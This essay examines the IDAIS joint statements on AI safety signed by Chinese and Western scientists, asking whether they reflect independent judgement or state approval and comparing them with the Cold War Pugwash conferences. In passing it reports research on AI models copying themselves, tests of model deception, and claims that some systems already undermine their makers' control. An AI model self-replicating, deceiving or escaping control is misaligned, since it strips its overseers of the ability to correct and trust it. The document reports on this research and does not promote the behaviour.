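A few signatories run companies that the proposed rules would restrict. Zhang Peng, the founder of Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, and Tang Jie, the firm's chief scientist, signed in Venice. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. They had more to lose than a professor if governments adopted the rules, but signing did not commit their companies to anything.

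### Laboratories, campaigners and governments in the West

Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who is also a professor at New York University, is the only employee of a leading Western AI developer on the lists. He signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks signed in Shanghai as director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The site also lists him as an adviser to xAI and the data company Scale AI. Max Tegmark of MIT, who signed in Oxford and Shanghai, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

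We learn less from the signatures of such organisations' directors than from the signature of somebody whose career depends on building AI quickly, because the directors were likely to sign anyway. A sceptic could say that they need the public to be frightened, but it seems at least as likely that they took these jobs because they were already frightened.

Several others have official ties. The British government publishes Bengio's International AI Safety Report, to which Russell, Yao and Zhang have contributed. Karine Perset of the OECD signed in Oxford, as did Sana Khareghani, who once headed the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. But the most official signatures come from Singapore, which belongs to neither bloc. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, signed twice, and Ong Chen Hui of the country's media and technology regulator signed once.

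A signature also shows less about the American government's views than about the Chinese government's. An American professor can sign a statement that the White House strongly opposes and go back to teaching, so the signature shows almost nothing about Washington's position. A Chinese professor at a public university who signs in Beijing and then presents the text to senior officials probably has reason to think they won't object.

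### Independent scientific judgement?

If the signatures record independent scientific judgement, four things should be true:

1. The signatories know enough about AI to judge its dangers.
2. Evidence persuaded them, rather than the interests of an employer or government.
3. They could have refused to sign without suffering for it.
4. The Chinese and Western groups reached their views separately, so that one group would not simply repeat the other's mistake.

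Hinton and Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind current AI, meet the first condition. So do younger researchers such as Xudong Pan of Fudan University, who signed in Shanghai and whose team tested whether models can copy themselves. Robinson and Fu Ying do not. It was sensible to invite them because the statements contain policy as well as science, but it would be a mistake to count their signatures as further scientific opinions.

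The second condition is hard to observe directly. The best sign of it is a signature that puts the signatory at a disadvantage or goes further than the employer would like. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Chinese government had not asked for such a prohibition, so sincere belief is the simplest explanation, at least for these two.

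Zhou's career is mildly reassuring about scientists' freedom to refuse. He didn't sign in Shanghai and went on to chair a national standards group, with Wei, who did sign, as one of his deputies. But people can feel pressure that doesn't show in their careers, and nobody knows who declined an invitation.

The condition about separate views is clearly not met. The signatories drafted each text in one room, and many had known each other for years. The shared understanding that the founders wanted is a good aim for a dialogue, but it makes the members less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Similarly, two laboratories provide much stronger evidence when they repeat an experiment separately than when they write it up together.

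### A position Beijing permits?

The argument that the statements reflect official Chinese approval starts with the signatories' employers. Of the 15 China-based signatories in Shanghai, 11 worked for public universities or state-backed institutes, five of them at Tsinghua. The argument also requires that officials knew what these people were signing, could have stopped it, and chose not to. They almost certainly knew, because the organisers held two of the meetings in China and presented both texts to senior officials. If all this is right, the Chinese state at least tolerated the statements.

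It is much harder to show that the state favoured them, or that its wishes shaped the wording. Officials have expressed some of the same concerns. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who wanted stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". But four China-based scientists had signed the Oxford statement much earlier, in which IDAIS (2023) warned of an existential risk as well as loss of control. The scientists may have influenced the officials as well as the reverse. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that Zhang said in Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies. Since he helped to found the dialogues, his word alone isn't enough to show that they did.

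A document from China's official scientific societies shows what government influence on the joint statements might have looked like. In April 2026, 16 societies affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology, which the Communist Party leads, issued a joint document on AI governance. According to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, they declared that they "strictly oppose technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive ‘small circles’". They also wanted AI to be safe and responsible, but their main complaint was exclusion. Weeks earlier, the association had boycotted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for refusing papers from certain Chinese scholars because of American sanctions.

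The London signatories, who met the same month, wrote nothing about hegemony. They placed "a particular responsibility" on the United States, China and other leading AI powers and called for arrangements among them, which is close to the kind of small circle the societies denounced. They named Interpol as a useful partner but not the United Nations, which the foreign ministry says should play the main role. In Venice, Chinese scientists had endorsed research on verification mechanisms inside AI chips. Beijing would have good reason to distrust such mechanisms because American firms design the most advanced chips.

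This suggests that nobody in the Chinese government wrote the text for the Chinese signatories, though it doesn't prove that they were acting against their government's wishes. There is good evidence that the government tolerated the text, but little that it actively sponsored it.

### People who were already worried?

The signatories were not a random sample. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023) described the purpose of the first meeting as preventing worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". Someone who thought extinction by AI was nonsense would have been unlikely to be invited or to accept.

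This explains the agreement only if the participants held their views before they came and people with other views stayed away. The core group's earlier views are easy to document. Hinton, Bengio, Song and Zhang all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting. The statement is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark and Hendrycks ran organisations devoted to the subject.

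The same people also appear together elsewhere. Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Brian Tse of Concordia AI are all on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Yao, Tse and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Three of the four speakers at Sanders's meeting, Xue, Tegmark and Zeng, were IDAIS signatories. Someone who reads about all these texts could easily mistake a fairly small group for a broad movement.

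There is less evidence about the people who didn't sign, because the organisers don't publish refusals. Selection also explains the executives' signatures less well, since nothing in the lists suggests that ByteDance's head of research or StepFun's co-founder had campaigned about extinction risk before they signed.

Because the signatories were selected, nobody can calculate from their signatures what share of Chinese or Western AI researchers agree with them, though this doesn't make them wrong. A dozen names can still show that some senior scientists in China take loss of control seriously enough to say so publicly. Western officials who believed there were no such scientists had to change their minds after the Oxford meeting, where there were four.

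### The English and Chinese texts

Comparing the translations is one way to check whether the Chinese signatories were telling foreigners one thing and their own public another. Tsinghua University published the London declaration in Chinese and English on the same Chinese page, and the two versions differ in several places.

| English text | Literal sense of the Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|
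| Non-state actors "with minimal capacity" | With extremely limited resources | Stresses means rather than ability |
| "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid | Chinese is stronger |
| Significant damage "is likely in the coming year" | May happen within the coming year | Chinese is weaker |
| "Domestic capacity" to test models | *Zizhu* (self-directed) capacity | Echoes official language on technological self-reliance |
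| "Trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | Hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of millions of lives | Less money, more lives |

The Chinese version makes the danger sound greater in some places and smaller in others, which looks more like hurried translation than policy. It multiplies the deaths by ten, which someone who wanted to calm Chinese readers would hardly have done. A translator who reads Chinese policy documents every day would naturally choose the word *zizhu*. The only difference with an obvious political use is in the footnote on non-state actors, where the Chinese leaves out hackers authorised by a government, and that may also be an accident.

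The Chinese translation keeps every sentence that an official might have wanted to soften, including those on China's particular responsibility and the danger of losing control of autonomous systems. It also keeps the advice that governments and developers should be most willing to delay the release of models with public weights. That advice would heavily affect Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest such models.

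Earlier statements show no clear softening either, and the Chinese version of the Oxford text is, if anything, stricter. The series' site does show different extracts from the Shanghai statement in English and Chinese. The English extract contains the claim that some systems already undermine their makers' control, while the Chinese extract is a line about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control for the sake of human wellbeing. But the Chinese line looks like the statement's subtitle, so the difference may only reflect the page layout.

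Comparing translations can't reveal topics the participants agreed to leave out before drafting. If everyone knew that the Chinese scientists couldn't sign a statement that mentioned surveillance or censorship, both versions would omit those topics and still match.

### Better evidence

All three explanations predict that these people would sign, so another signature of the same kind would do little to distinguish between the explanations. What the signatories tell Chinese audiences when no foreigners are listening would be better evidence. The little that is public is consistent with their English statements. Tsinghua posted the full London text on a Chinese page that mainly Chinese readers will see, and Zhou spoke about frontier risks to a domestic standards group. But a university notice reaches few people, and any speaker at a standards meeting would be expected to talk about risk.

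Concern about extreme risks also exists outside the dialogues. In Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a senior Chinese legal scholar argues that the central government should be able to pause the development or use of AI systems that pose existential risks. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese experts raise such risks only for foreign audiences, but it does not show how common the view is. Measuring that would require an anonymous survey of Chinese AI researchers, with a sample chosen independently of the dialogues' organisers.

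The most revealing test would come if Beijing's position changed, for example if the government began to describe loss of control of AI as an American scare story. Scientists who kept warning about it would show that they believed it themselves. If they suddenly went silent, that would suggest official permission had mattered a great deal, though they might have stopped out of fear without changing their minds. A Western equivalent would be an Anthropic employee signing a statement that condemned one of Anthropic's releases.

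### Does China gain if American firms slow down?

Some doubters see a strategic motive. American companies lead in AI, so a general slowdown gives Chinese companies time to catch up. On this view, Beijing gains by letting its professors sign warnings that Americans will take more seriously than Chinese firms do. The suspicion has some basis, since the Straits Times reports that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

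Chinese commentators make the same accusation in reverse. Olcott and colleagues report that when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve America's lead, the Global Times, a party newspaper, quoted an unnamed expert who thought his motives were mainly commercial. The expert also warned against turning AI safety into a zero-sum contest. Xue told Sanders that talk of a race between the two countries was inaccurate, because companies from elsewhere might lead in future. Neither side can warn the other about a real danger if each treats the other's warnings as tricks.

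The wording of the statements also fits poorly with a strategic motive to hold back American companies. The red lines would bind Chinese developers as much as American ones, and delays for models with public weights would hurt Chinese firms in particular. A text with that aim would have concentrated on the size of training runs, where American companies benefit from their advantage in chips.

But the doubters are right that the Chinese signatories cannot make their government comply. If American firms slowed down because of a joint statement and Chinese firms did not, China would gain, however sincere the professors were. Confidence in Yao's character cannot prevent this. The remedy is verification, which the London signatories left out.

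### Do the signatories speak for the field?

Other critics rightly say that these 58 people do not represent AI research. Apart from Bowman, the list includes nobody from the American companies that build the most capable systems, and most working engineers in either country have never been asked. Even experts who take part in informal talks told Olcott and colleagues that the two sides rank the threats differently, so people can accept the same list of dangers but disagree about which to deal with first.

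Defenders can reply that scientific advice rarely comes from a representative sample. A government that wants to know whether a bridge is safe asks a few engineers who have studied it, and judges them by their reasons. This is a fair reply for claims that others can check, such as Pan's experiments on self-replication or the tests of deception that the Shanghai signatories cited. It is less convincing for a forecast like the Oxford statement's "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", because there is no agreed test for it and the reader has to rely much more on the participants' judgement.

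## What Pugwash did in the Cold War

Historians credit the Pugwash conferences with four things, which together make up the Pugwash role: joint technical work by scientists from East and West, the spread of ideas into governments, a private channel between the two sides, and lasting trust between rival experts. Each is easier to claim than to show, so the table lists what would have to happen to justify the claim.

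| Function | What has to happen | Main Cold War case |
|---|---|---|
| Joint technical work | Experts from both sides work on one problem and sign one solution | Sealed seismic stations, 1962 |
| Spread of ideas | Participants take an argument home and their government acts on it | Limits on missile defence, 1964 to 1972 |
| Private channel | People with access to governments try out ideas without committing anyone | Messages to Hanoi, 1967 |
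| Lasting trust | Contacts survive political crises and later work builds on them | Soviet-American talks of the 1980s |

### The manifesto and the first conference

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with far more force than expected. Fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat in waters that were supposed to be safe. The crew fell ill and one man died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe how the accident broke the secrecy around the new weapons and started a public argument about fallout, in which scientists disputed official claims that it did little harm.

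The philosopher Bertrand Russell responded with a manifesto, which he worked out with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and published in July 1955. Albert Einstein was among the eleven signatories, ten of whom held or later won a Nobel prize. They warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt and urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Nobody from the Soviet Union signed, and the only signatory from the Communist bloc was Leopold Infeld of Poland.

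The meeting took two years to arrange. Russell wanted it to be visibly neutral, so he kept it apart from Joliot-Curie's Communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, gathered in the fishing village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, hosted and paid for the meeting.

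The organisers invited people as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Participants talked in private, then published a statement of their main findings and recommendations. A standing committee chose the participants, topics and location. The committee began with three British members, one American and one Russian, and from 1958 it had three members from each country, so the Soviet members had a say in whom Pugwash invited. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project, ran the office in London until 1973.

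Eaton's money soon became a liability because many Americans thought his anti-war activities were pro-Soviet. Within about two years the committee broke with him to protect its reputation for neutrality. An Austrian foundation paid for most of the third and fourth conferences, when Austria's government wanted the country to become a centre of nuclear diplomacy. In the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid. In Communist countries the academy was a state body, so its funding also exposed the committee to suspicion.

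Attendance grew from 22 in 1957 to 175 in London in 1962. That was too many people for a private discussion, and in 1964 the committee added small study groups. Much of what historians now credit to Pugwash happened in small groups like these, or at meetings that participants arranged themselves.

### Detecting underground tests

In 1958 the American, Soviet and British governments began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the hardest question was how to detect violations. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can detect, but an underground explosion may leave only a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. American physicists had also calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge, deep cavern might make its signal up to 300 times weaker.

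In 1959, official experts from both sides met to settle the technical facts but quarrelled along national lines over data and instruments. Their shared training in physics did not make them agree when they spoke for their governments. As a remedy, the US government proposed that foreign teams inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

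At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed using automatic seismic stations to reduce the need for inspections. Each country would accept stations on its soil in sealed boxes, with no foreign staff, and could not tamper with a box without breaking the seal. Instruments near a tremor record it more clearly than instruments thousands of kilometres away, so there would be fewer unexplained tremors to inspect.

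The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December. He offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans reduced their demand to seven inspections but would go no lower. Khrushchev maintained that Americans had privately let his negotiators believe three would be enough, and he was angry when the US government asked for more. Informal contacts had helped to produce the compromise on stations, but they may also have produced this misunderstanding, because nobody could say with authority how far an unofficial hint could be relied on.

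In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so it needed neither the stations nor the inspections. The London proposal succeeded as joint technical work, since scientists from both sides put their names to one design and a head of government adopted it within four months. But the treaty avoided the problem the scientists had solved, and both superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

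The treaty also had other causes. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the historian John Krige notes that the US State Department's own short history links the treaty's origins to public attention to fallout. Pugwash scientists had discussed radiation since their first meeting, but newspapers and mass protest movements had discussed it too. There was also at least one rival channel. Pietrobon (2016) shows that the magazine editor Norman Cousins visited Khrushchev twice, in 1962 and 1963, as President Kennedy's emissary to get the talks moving again.

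The idea of putting foreign instruments on Soviet soil returned a generation later, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, counts the eventual acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of scientists and activists working across the blocs.

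### How an argument against missile defence reached Moscow

In the early 1960s a number of American scientists concluded that missiles built to shoot down other missiles were dangerous, for two reasons. The cheapest way to counter a missile defence is to build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it, so defences speed up an arms race. They also make a crisis more likely to end in war.

The second reason is that a defence can make it safer to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. Against a full attack the defence hardly matters, because 800 missiles get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's missiles on the ground, its defence can stop the 200 that are left. The side that fires first might therefore escape retaliation. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before the other does.

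The best-known account of how this argument reached the Soviet government is in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Evangelista. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (2022), Rani examined how strong the evidence was for each step of that account.

The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann wrote a paper on missile defence and the arms race for the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. Later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he had become more sympathetic, according to two of the Americans who met him both before and after. This is good evidence that one important person changed his mind, but accounts of his views vary, and very little evidence survives of what his colleagues thought.

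The conference itself did not persuade him. Rani concludes that the smaller meetings outside it were crucial, but were possible only because Pugwash had introduced the scientists to each other. In 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to talk about nuclear policy. By 1965, a bilateral study group led by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty was also meeting, and it continued for ten years.

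Soviet policy took much longer to change. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what looked like a new anti-missile system through Moscow. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier and the country's second most powerful man, why defences would lead to more offensive missiles. Kosygin rejected the argument and said that defence was moral and attack was not. The scientists had evidently still not convinced him more than three years after Udaipur.

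There were still signs of movement that year. At a Pugwash meeting, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official opposed them. Political leaders learned of their disagreement. In December, Soviet officials attended a session of Doty's study group.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile launchers. Two years later they reduced this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

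Some scientists who had attended Pugwash could reach the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, or members of the commission on arms control, so they certainly had the connections to influence the decision. There is very little direct evidence that they used those connections to argue against missile defence, though Soviet secrecy would explain why. Brezhnev and Kosygin also heard the argument from American officials, as Glassboro shows, and would have heard it without Pugwash.

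The hardest question about unofficial diplomacy's most famous success is whether Soviet leaders needed to hear the scientists' argument at all. If Soviet engineers had already told them that missile defence would not work, they gave up almost nothing by accepting a ban, and could have signed it simply to improve relations with Washington. If they still hoped the technology would work, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument probably provided one. Rani thinks the two possibilities are about equally likely, which seems a fair reading of thin evidence.

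### A channel that governments could use or ignore

Rotblat wrote in about 1967 that Pugwash let people air ideas "before they were taken up officially". Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group, described it similarly in a 1972 report. He valued the meetings because well-informed people talked there and could then unofficially brief the parts of their governments that handled the same problems.

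This works only if governments listen, so the channel became more useful as its participants became more senior. They included Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. American delegates sometimes kept in close touch with the White House because doing so made them more credible to foreigners. But Evangelista and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to its arms control agency to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

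The clearest use of the channel was in diplomacy over the Vietnam War, not arms control. Around a small Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, Kissinger talked with two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovitch and Raymond Aubrac, about ending the war. Aubrac was an old acquaintance of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. The two went to Hanoi that summer, and for several months Kissinger passed messages between them and Washington. The exchange failed in October, but it let both governments explore terms for talks without admitting it. Kubbig (1998) calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" in the Cold War and in Vietnam, and adds that the records also show the forum's limits.

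Rani found no evidence that either superpower used Pugwash to tell the other about its missile defence plans or negotiating position. Governments sent those messages through official negotiators. Pugwash was better suited to explaining why an arms limit might be in both sides' interest than to telling one side what the other would accept.

### Trust between scientists and its limits

Rotblat remarked in 1958 that holding the meetings was as important as their subjects. Participants kept meeting after Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, after the Cuban missile crisis and during the Vietnam War, although some conferences included sharp attacks on the United States.

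They also had successors. In 1981, when US-Soviet relations were close to their worst in two decades, the US National Academy of Sciences began a dialogue on arms control with a group from the Soviet academy led by the physicist Evgenii Velikhov. The *Physics Today* article *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* contrasts this with the looser cooperation that the Federation of American Scientists, a campaigning group, could pursue because it was not advising the American government.

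In April 1985 Soviet officials were saying that there could be no disarmament while President Reagan pursued "Star Wars", his plan for defences against missiles. The federation's head, Jeremy Stone, was in Moscow that month and advised them to start with disarmament instead. He argued that if both sides began to reduce their offensive missiles, Americans would lose interest in Star Wars and Congress would not pay for it. The advice was about American politics more than physics, and Soviet listeners had to trust that Stone was not simply trying to win a concession for his own side, which is the kind of trust that comes from years of acquaintance.

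Rani doubts that friendships between scientists at Pugwash made officials more confident that the other side would keep its word. The friendships mattered mainly because scientists heard each other out, which explains how a sceptical delegation head came to reconsider missile defence within a year.

Scientists living under a dictatorship could also face consequences for political criticism at Pugwash that their Western colleagues did not. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak Pugwash group begged the committee not to discuss the invasion at its next conference. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended.

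### Was the Soviet delegation an arm of the state?

In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a critical analysis of Pugwash, and its harshest opponents called it a Communist front. Much of the criticism was accurate. The Soviet authorities chose the Soviet delegates and hoped they would spread propaganda. At least one Soviet participant was an agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Moscow also controlled which Czechoslovak scientists could attend and sometimes decided which subjects were suitable.

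Defenders reply that the Soviet delegates were useful because of this closeness to the state. A dissident in Moscow who agreed with an American paper on missile defence had no way to bring it before Brezhnev, but respected members of the academy did. Evangelista contrasts the Soviet Union, where scientists' prestige gave them privileged access to the leadership, with the United States, where scientists competed with many other groups for the government's attention.

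The reply holds only if the delegates could change their minds, since delegates who only repeated their instructions would have taken no new ideas home. The best evidence that they could is the delegation head's change of view in 1964. Delegates had to depart from the official line sometimes to be of any use to their Western colleagues, but those who did so too openly could lose their places.

Western delegates were less independent than they liked to think. Krige argues that Wiesner needed no coaching because he would naturally present the views under discussion in Washington. West Germany's chancellor regarded the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker as a reliable defender of his country's interests. The British founders, Russell and Rotblat, were independent, and their government distrusted them for it. Independent delegates on either side seldom had influence, and a conference of only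 dissenters would have had few ways to reach decision-makers.

Pugwash also compromised to gain influence. The manifesto's signatories had hoped for a world without nuclear war or nuclear weapons, but by the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates mostly took nuclear deterrence for granted and discussed how to make it safer. Some Japanese members considered this a betrayal of the manifesto. Their objection had merit, but no government with nuclear weapons was willing to give them up, and the limits on missile defence rest entirely on the logic of deterrence that those members rejected.

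### Historians on cause and effect

Nobody disputes that the scientists met, or that several treaties followed. Historians disagree about how much the first had to do with the second.

Evangelista gives the scientists the most credit, arguing in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and doctors working across the blocs helped change Soviet policy under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev. His opponents think such groups had negligible influence and credit the Reagan administration with ending the Cold War. Their objection is stronger for the 1980s than for the treaties of 1963 and 1972, which Reagan had no part in.

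Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, puts the decisive work inside the United States. He uses the theory of epistemic communities, which are networks of experts whose knowledge policymakers rely on. Members of such a community share four things:

- values
- beliefs about what causes what
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy they want to see adopted

In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists formed a community of experts around the idea of arms control. According to Adler, the American government adopted their ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through Pugwash. He lists other reasons why Soviet leaders signed arms control agreements in 1972. They feared America's lead in technology, wanted formal recognition as its equal, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy.

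The two accounts can be combined. Adler explains where the argument against missile defence came from and why Washington took it up, and Evangelista explains how people in Moscow came to believe, or at least understand, an argument that came from a rival. They differ over what would have happened without Pugwash. The scientists only saved some time if official talks could have persuaded Soviet leaders anyway, but they were essential if those leaders would have dismissed the idea as an American trick until their own experts vouched for it. Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro gives the second view some support, because official talks had just failed.

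Kraft and colleagues are more cautious about Pugwash's influence. They think it arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly. They doubt that it was an epistemic community and regard it as closer to an international non-governmental organisation. The dispute over deterrence supports their doubt, since members who disagreed about whether nuclear weapons kept the peace did not share a belief about causes. The American arms controllers fit the theory better, although Adler concedes that they too were an alliance of several factions.

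Paul Rubinson's *Redefining Science* is more pessimistic about scientists' power, at least in the United States. He argues that the American government treated moral objections to nuclear weapons as emotional and unscientific, and that many scientists responded by making only technical arguments. On this view, governments changed scientists at least as much as the reverse. Pugwash's shift from abolition to deterrence fits his argument, although scientists might have made that shift simply because abolition looked hopeless.

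The disagreement is partly due to limited and unreliable evidence. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, names the private nature of the conferences among the difficulties, and many official records on nuclear weapons remain secret. Some surviving documents are also unreliable. In his 1972 report to the leadership of the Soviet academy, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But he was writing to justify continued support for his group, so he had a strong incentive to make the list long.

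The evidence is strongest that Pugwash gave rival scientists a place to talk and changed some of their minds. It is reasonable to think this contributed to the ABM Treaty. The evidence that Pugwash produced the test ban is weaker, and for most of the other treaties on Millionshchikov's list there is little evidence beyond his own claim.

### China leaves and returns

One of the 22 scientists at the first conference was Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist from Beijing. The historian Gordon Barrett found that the Communist Party picked Chinese delegates more for political reliability than for scientific knowledge, told them what positions to take, and questioned them when they came home, according to Krige's summary in the 2019 forum. Barrett believes the Party wanted to improve China's image and win influence on the foreign left while hiding its plans to build a bomb.

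Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash conferences after the Moscow conference at the end of 1960, when relations between China and the Soviet Union were breaking down. Kraft's *From Dissent to Diplomacy* calls the same conference a "breakthrough in East-West dialogue". China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Barrett regards the test as a major reason for the final break, because Chinese delegates could no longer pose as opponents of the bomb.

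Krige finds this account too hostile. Other countries also pursued national aims at Pugwash, and having nuclear weapons did not disqualify a country, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had them. He also sees no evidence that Western participants were fooled. The quarrel with Moscow explains when the Chinese scientists stopped attending better than the bomb does, because they had stayed away for almost four years before the test.

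Pugwash's reputation rests mainly on the 1963 test ban and the talks on missile defence, and China took part in neither. Its government denounced the test ban as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. Pugwash's record is therefore much better evidence of what such meetings could do between Americans and Russians, who had rough military parity and a shared fear of war, than of what they could do with China.

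Chinese scientists returned to Pugwash in the 1980s, and other contacts followed. A school on disarmament that Italian Pugwash members had founded in 1966 later held many seminars in China. In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences, which was already talking to Soviet scientists, began a similar dialogue on arms control with a Chinese group. In the 1990s, scientists from Chinese and American nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. That exchange collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Such cooperation is unusually valuable because weapons scientists know the subject best, but their knowledge of secrets also makes it unusually fragile.

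None of these later talks has a reputation like that of the missile defence discussions, perhaps partly because they were less unusual. Evangelista observes that Chinese and Americans outside government have far more contact than Soviets and Americans ever did, so a meeting of arms control scientists is less special. He also notes that China's economy has been growing relative to America's, whereas the Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, which gave its leaders a stronger reason to save money on weapons. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet academicians had, and whether China's leaders would follow their advice if the security establishment objected.

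## What governments did afterwards

A joint statement influenced a government if the government did something because of it, or did it sooner or differently. Officials rarely explain why they acted, so the evidence has to come from four tests:

- Access: did anyone involved in the decision hear the proposal?
- Timing: did the decision follow the proposal, with enough time in between for officials to use it?
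- Matching content: does the decision include something specific to the proposal, and not just an idea that many others had too?
- Counterfactual: would the government have done much the same if the scientists had never met?

A government decision can pass the tests of access, timing and content even if the scientists had no influence on it, because other pressures may have led to the same decision. There were many such pressures between 2023 and 2026, including accidents at AI laboratories, appeals from company chiefs, and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

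### Human control in Chinese official speech

Chinese leaders often say that AI must remain under human control. Premier Li Qiang said it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the fourth IDAIS dialogue ended there, and President Xi Jinping has said it several times since. The phrase is older than the dialogues, though it resembles the language of their statements. In 2021, China's science ministry published ethical norms that would keep AI "always under human control" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). In July 2023, according to MIRI, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Oxford signatories wrote their shutdown clause three months later.

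Li's speech also came too soon after the Shanghai dialogue for the dialogue to have influenced it much. Concordia AI, whose staff heard him speak, thought his main messages were very similar to those of his 2024 speech.

Some of the ideas seem to have travelled the other way, from Chinese policy into the dialogues. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 norms, and Fu Ying led work in 2019 on principles that included keeping AI controllable. Both later signed IDAIS statements. Xue was also the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. It came out in July 2024, two months before the Venice signatories used the same phrase as their title. The phrase may have had other sources, but Chinese scientists probably didn't learn it from Western ones.

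The scientists had access to officials. They showed their text to senior officials in Beijing in March 2024, though there is no public account of what those officials did with it. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's party secretary together with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI "must remain under human control". Long's ministry had published that principle four years earlier, so Hinton can't have introduced him to it, though hearing it from a Nobel laureate may have strengthened his belief in it.

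Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the best-documented briefing on AI to China's top leaders when he addressed the Politburo in April 2025. According to Concordia AI, he first spoke publicly about the safety of the most advanced systems that July, when he warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have read the IDAIS statements, but his case shows that Chinese leaders have advisers outside IDAIS who can tell them about loss of control.

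### China's AI safety association

The scientists' best claim to influence is the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about its origins and credit a small group of well-connected experts, including Yao, Xue and Fu Ying. All three have signed IDAIS statements. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, co-hosted the launch and, five months later, the Shanghai dialogue.

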